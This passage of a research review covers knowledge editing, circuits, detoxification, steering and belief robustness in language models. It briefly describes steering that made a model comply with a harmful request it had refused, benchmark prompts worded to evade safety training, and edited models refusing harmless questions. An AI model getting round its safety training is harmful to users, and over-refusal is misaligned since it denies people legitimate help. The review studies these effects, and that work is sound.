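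It is less clear why CaKE worked better. The LoRA baseline trained only on the raw facts, while CaKE also trained on reasoning tasks, so its advantage could come partly from extra training of any kind. A fairer control would have trained LoRA on an equal number of varied tasks designed without reference to circuits. The advantage also shrank from about 30 points on the 8B model to 12 on the 70B model. The team had the computing power to test only one other method at that size, MeLLo, which supplies new facts through the prompt. It scored 6.4%, but the researchers noted that models often failed to follow its instructions, so this was a weak test of prompting.

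*Reason-KE++* (2025) reports that in 1,852 of the benchmark's cases, the object of a supporting fact is also the final answer. A model could therefore score well by repeating an answer it had just learned. This shortcut was available to every method, so it doesn't by itself explain CaKE's lead, but it makes the scores a less reliable measure of reasoning.

Yao and his co-authors say they studied only factual questions that the model answers directly. Many current models write out intermediate steps, which turns a multi-hop question into a series of simpler ones. The problem that CaKE addresses may therefore matter less in these models. *CaKE* discusses this approach without testing it, but points out that errors still occur in the written steps.

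### How circuits form during further training

Yao also worked on two studies of how circuits develop as a model learns new material. He was second of eight authors on the earlier one, *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The team continued training four small models on invented biographies and tracked the circuits over time with a faster method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients.

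The models learned new facts about familiar people more easily than facts about completely new ones. To see how the circuits changed, the researchers calculated their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P(e)* log *P(e)*

*P(e)* is an edge's share of the circuit's total importance, so *H* falls as importance concentrates in fewer edges. *H* fell quickly at first, then more slowly, which Ou and colleagues interpret as a shift from forming the circuit to refining it. They also found that the middle and later layers learned to extract facts before the lower layers developed richer information about each person.

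The structure that emerged by the time of this shift seems to affect how well the circuits perform. The team took the layout of GPT-2 Small's circuits from before and after the shift and tested each throughout training. The later layouts eventually performed 54% better on average. None of the models had more than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether much larger models learn the same way.

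The other study, *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea from single facts to concepts. Its first author is Barry Menglong Yao, and Yunzhi Yao is third of seven. The researchers gave real concepts invented names, taught them to a model, and then trained it on unrelated biographies to see what it would forget. GPT-2 Large tended to learn concepts with denser circuits more strongly and later forget them more. The correlations were about 0.45 for learning and 0.46 for forgetting, so circuit density is a useful but far from exact predictor of both.

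Similar concepts also interfered with each other. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside closely related ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 57.5%, compared with 75.9% when it learned the concept alongside the least related ones. Ou and colleagues found that related knowledge is easier to learn, but their result concerned new facts about people the model already knew, whereas here the model had to learn many similar concepts at once. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable pattern when editing rules of logical reasoning. An edit to one rule affected another more when the two rules' circuits overlapped more.

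To test a practical use for these findings, Barry Menglong Yao and colleagues repeated some of the earlier material during the later training, choosing concepts whose circuits suggested a high risk of forgetting. With 1% of the material repeated, GPT-2 Large kept 22.5% accuracy, compared with 11.8% when concepts were chosen at random. With half of it repeated, the gap was smaller, at 86.5% compared with 82.5%. The team tested this strategy on only one model and one dataset, and describes it as a proof of concept.

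### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

The best-known objection to this line of research predates *Knowledge Circuits*. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied causal tracing, the technique used to choose which layer ROME edits. Causal tracing scrambles the subject of a prompt, restores the model's original activity at one place, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. If this shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there.

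Tracing results barely helped predict how well ROME could edit a fact in GPT-J. Across 652 facts, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet editing the usual layers still worked.

More recent evidence is mixed but gives further reason for caution. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing results correlated almost perfectly with editing success in one of these models (0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33).

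This is a serious objection to choosing a single layer by tracing, but it applies less to Yao's work. *CaKE* cites the objection, trains every layer, and uses circuits mainly to choose what to train the model to do. Hase and colleagues also tested mainly reliability, generalization and locality. ROME raised the probability of the new answer by over 96% of the possible amount at every layer they tested except the last, so the choice of layer could make little difference. Multi-hop questions are a better test because edits often fail on them.

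### Circuit-based editing in 2026

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, ran a test of this kind with a method called MCircKE. They criticise CaKE for relying on training data to reorganise the model. MCircKE first finds the circuit for a multi-hop question and then applies LoRA only to the components in it. On 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, this gave 67.7% multi-hop accuracy, compared with 39.3% for training the whole network and 15.1% for training a random selection of components of the same size.

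Where an edit is made therefore seems to matter for multi-hop editing, at least in this small model. However, MCircKE finds the circuit with a prompt that already links the relevant facts, and in practice someone editing a model may not know which questions users will later ask.

MCircKE also scored higher than CaKE on a revised version of MQuAKE-CF in all four models that Zhao and colleagues tested (multi-hop accuracy in percent):

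| Model | MCircKE | CaKE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-J | 59.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2 | 35.4 |

Adding CaKE's training data to MCircKE raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on four-hop questions from 41.5% to 49.3%, but lowered its overall accuracy to 47.3%. Zhao and colleagues tested MCircKE with only one edit at a time, and finding a circuit for each edit requires extra computation. The main comparison in *ACE* (2025), which presents another method for multi-hop editing, leaves out CaKE, so it does not help settle the ranking.

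The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the hardest to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that ROME, at 39.0%, did better than CaKE, but on the same version of the benchmark, Yao and colleagues had reported 63.1% for CaKE and only 8.8% for ROME. Yao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model. Zhao and colleagues do not specify which version they used, and the two teams may have used different settings. But a gap this large, with the order of the two methods reversed, means that CaKE's advantage depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Only an independent comparison under identical conditions would show whether MCircKE is the better method.

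## Can editing also change a model's behaviour and beliefs?

Editing a fact replaces one answer with another, but a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests has no single answer to replace. It also has no named subject, which methods like ROME need. Yao has co-authored several papers on other ways to change behaviour, and two on whether a model keeps a correct answer when its prompt contains misleading text. He was not the first author of any of them. Most of the experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

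### Reducing harmful output with one example

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editing method called DINM and a benchmark called SafeEdit. Mengru Wang was the lead author, and Yao was the sixth of ten authors. SafeEdit covers nine categories of harmful request. It tests whether an edited model responds safely to the request used for the edit and to other requests and wordings meant to get around its safety training.

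DINM needs only one harmful request, with a safe response and an unsafe one. It works in two steps:

1. It runs both responses through the model and finds the layer *ℓ* where the resulting internal activity, *h*, differs most, which is the layer with the largest value of ‖*h*(safe) − *h*(unsafe)‖.
2. It trains one feed-forward matrix in that layer for a few steps to make the safe response more likely. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question.

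DINM raised the share of safe responses to the altered requests from 43.5% to 86.7% for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. The best of the other editing methods reached 74% and 66%, respectively. DINM also adds a short instruction to every query, but the instruction alone raised safety much less. Editing a random layer of Mistral-7B, rather than the one DINM selects, gave an average safety score of 68% across all the tests, compared with 97%.

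The edits had side effects. Mistral-7B's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and the model sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Edited models also tended to repeat themselves.

The paper's most ambitious claim is that ordinary safety training may only suppress harmful tendencies. To test this, Mengru Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates how toxic a set of parameters is. In Mistral-7B, two standard training methods left the toxicity of the selected parameters almost unchanged but shifted the activity flowing into them. The researchers suggest that other harmful inputs could therefore still activate these parameters. DINM left the incoming activity unchanged and reduced the parameters' toxicity by 2.72%.

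This is weak evidence that DINM removes the source of the problem. DINM freezes everything before the matrix it edits, so the activity entering that matrix can't change for a given input. A 2.72% reduction is also small compared with the change in the model's responses. The authors call the mechanism hypothetical.

### Are the edited models really safer?

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Central China Normal University later questioned the safety scores in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, because a safety classifier may accept a response that is merely broken, such as the word "Car" over and over. They used DINM on six models and checked 50 responses from each for repetition as well as harm. Unsafe responses largely disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost entirely repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B responded safely without noticeable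 repetition.

Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Dong and colleagues also made ten edits in sequence, each for a different harmful request. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. In most models, edits made in English did little to improve safety in other languages.

These findings also cast doubt on a later score for DINM. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) reports that DINM made LLaMA3-8B-Instruct respond safely to 99% of altered requests on average. If that model was mostly repeating itself, as Dong and colleagues found with Llama3-8B, the score is little evidence that it had learned to refuse. Mengru Wang and colleagues disclosed the repetition in 2024, but they measured fluency separately and did not count repetitive responses as safety failures. Their percentages therefore probably overstate how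 often a user would receive a useful refusal.

### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. In one common method, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and average the differences in its internal activity. Adding the resulting vector to a layer as the model runs makes its output more cheerful. A coefficient sets the strength of the effect, and removing the vector restores the original behaviour.

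*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a toolkit for steering, with Ziwen Xu as lead author and Yao seventh of ten. Unlike the original EasyEdit, it is designed for adjustable changes to qualities such as sentiment, personality and reasoning style. The method just described produced moderate improvements in Gemma-2-9B. The share of outputs that passed an automatic toxicity test rose from 58.3% to 64.7%, and the share with positive sentiment rose from 59.4% to 72.8%. With an automatically generated prompt instead, the shares were 59.0% and 67.0%.

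*EasyEdit2* warns that a higher coefficient doesn't always work better and can make a model's behaviour unstable. It also warns about misuse, and one of its examples shows the risk, because steering led a model to agree to a harmful request that it had previously refused.

### Why strong steering damages the output

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to explain this instability. Ziwen Xu was again the lead author, and Yao was sixth of twelve. They first showed that fine-tuning, LoRA and steering all alter the same calculation. A layer normally multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed vector *b*. After any of these interventions, the output is:

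*h′* = (*W* + *m*₁Δ*W*)*h* + (*b* + *m*₂Δ*b*)

The coefficients *m*₁ and *m*₂ set the strength of the change. Fine-tuning a layer can change both *W* and *b*, LoRA changes *W* through two small matrices, and steering changes only *b*. A steering vector therefore shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input, while the effect of changing *W* depends on the input.

To compare the methods, the team measured preference, the model's tendency towards a chosen quality, and utility, its ability to complete the task. Suppose the task is to write a restaurant review and the chosen quality is positivity. A review that praises the food shows a positive preference. A jumble of words and symbols has low utility, even if one of the words is "wonderful". For each question, the team took a positive answer *A*₊ and a matching negative answer *A*₋, then calculated:

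preference = log [*P*(*A*₊) / *P*(*A*₋)]

utility = log [(*P*(*A*₊) + *P*(*A*₋)) / (1 − *P*(*A*₊) − *P*(*A*₋))]

Preference rises when the positive answer becomes more likely relative to the negative one. Utility falls when the two answers together become less likely.

All three kinds of intervention produced similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the strength *m* increased, preference at first rose roughly in proportion and then levelled off. Utility was generally highest when *m* was near zero and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction.

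The explanation offered is geometric. On inputs that a model handles well, its internal activity stays near a limited region, which the authors call a manifold. A small push can change the model's preference while keeping the activity near this region. A larger push moves the activity too far away for the later layers to interpret it reliably. The authors represent this loss by a factor *D*(*m*), which shrinks as the activity moves away from the region:

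preference = (*αm* + *β*) *D*(*m*) + *c*

utility = *β′D*(*m*) + *c′*

Here *α* measures how well the push lines up with the chosen quality, and the other letters are constants. Utility depends on *m* only through *D*(*m*), while the push also raises preference directly.

These formulas accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But *D*(*m*) has several adjustable parameters, so it could fit a smooth decline even if the geometric explanation were wrong. The utility measure also considers only two prepared answers, so measured utility would fall if the model became more likely to write an equally good review in other words.

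The trade-off has more support than the explanation for it. Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DINM, where stronger edits removed more unsafe responses but caused more repetition.

The team then used its analysis to design SPLIT, a training method meant to keep both answers likely while widening the gap between them. With steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of the chosen quality, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for RePS, the best earlier method. However, RePS scored slightly higher in two of the six combinations of model and intervention, and this test had only 80 questions. The authors say they have largely not explored long conversations or safety-critical content.

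### Predicting behaviour before training

Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. A model may name pandas as its favourite animal more often after fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated data. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to predict such changes in advance. Mengru Wang was the lead author, and Yao was the fourth of seven authors.

Their method, MDF, is closely related to steering. It averages a model's internal activity over the proposed training examples, then adds this average to the model's activity while the model answers test questions. If the answers shift, training on those examples might cause a similar shift. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in percent.

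| Target | Before training | Predicted by MDF | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions were close. For Reagan, MDF predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the change, and for New York City it predicted the wrong direction. It still did better than a keyword search or GPT-4o's judgement of the data, neither of which detected any of the biases.

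MDF used about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could serve as a quick warning sign, but it can't yet reliably predict the size of a change. The researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which would be difficult to identify when the real outcome is unknown. They tested models with 12 to 32 billion parameters on datasets made up entirely of biased examples, and left mixed datasets for future work.

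### Does a model keep a correct answer under pressure?

A correct fact is of limited use if misleading text in the prompt is enough to change the model's answer. The two papers on beliefs study this problem. In both, "belief" means an answer or conclusion that a model maintains, and does not imply that the model understands it as a person would.

Haoming Xu was the lead author of *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026), and Yao was third of ten authors. The researchers started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other AI agents in the conversation favoured that answer.

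The authors suggest that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the two:

NCB = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₘ*)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *pₘ* are the corresponding rates for *m* related questions. The team then tested the model on questions it had always answered correctly, adding wrong answers from other agents and misleading passages from supposedly authoritative sources. Some of these passages contained only true statements, but about the wrong person.

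With one piece of interference from other agents, Qwen3-30B kept 82% accuracy on roughly the third of facts with the highest NCB scores and 71% on those with the lowest. NCB was therefore a useful but far from perfect indicator. Both figures are well above 33.8%, so the size of the collapse depends heavily on the kind and amount of interference. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse.

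To make newly learned facts more robust, the team first trained a model on paraphrases of each fact. They froze one copy as a teacher, then trained another to give the teacher's answers even when related or irrelevant text came first. On 100 facts new to Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy under interference was 60.6%, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two ordinary training methods. The paper describes this as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, which roughly matches the difference in percentage points. The test covered only one model and facts that don't change over time.

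Haoming Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method for making a model's answers harder to change could also make false information harder to correct.

### When should new information change an answer?

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026), Haoming Xu, Weihong Xu and colleagues tested whether models change their conclusions only when the evidence requires it. The two Xus were joint lead authors, and Yao was fifth of nine. The problem also arises outside such tests. A separate study, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), found that long conversations and reading could shift both a model's stated views and its choice of tools.

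In one of the two tasks, the model must work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. Suppose the possible rules include "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10", and the model learns that [3, 8, 1] fits the rule. It should eliminate the first possibility and keep the second. If a later message corrects this to say that [3, 8, 1] does not fit, the model should restore the first and eliminate the second. The other task uses instrument readings to narrow down the possible faults in an electrical circuit. A program calculates the correct list of possibilities at every turn.

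The researchers measured three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay means changing the list when new evidence adds nothing.
- Failed Update means not revising the list correctly after a correction.
- Failed Isolation means giving a wrong list because of irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, after giving the right one without it.

They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model according to how much its list overlapped with the correct one. The table shows the percentage of failures for Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on the number task alone.

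| Failure | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | 47.0 | 6.0 | 43.2 | 20.0 |
| Failed Update | 60.0 | 8.0 | 62.7 | 21.4 |
| Failed Isolation | 83.7 | 18.6 | 95.4 | 34.9 |

Even one error in several attempts counted as a failure. The model improved on circuits without training on them and learned to ignore irrelevant text although its training contained none. Failure rates fell by 70.9% on average across both models and both tasks, including tasks a model had not trained on. Written instructions to track the evidence helped much less and sometimes increased failures.

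Steering reduced failure rates by 46.1% across the two tasks, which suggests that some of these errors can be corrected without further training. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus also made substantial errors in a smaller test on the number task, so larger models have the problem too. The team tested reinforcement learning only on models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Both tasks also have a fixed list of possible answers and clearly marked evidence. In an ordinary conversation, a model would first have to judge which statements count as evidence, and no program could calculate the right conclusion to reward.
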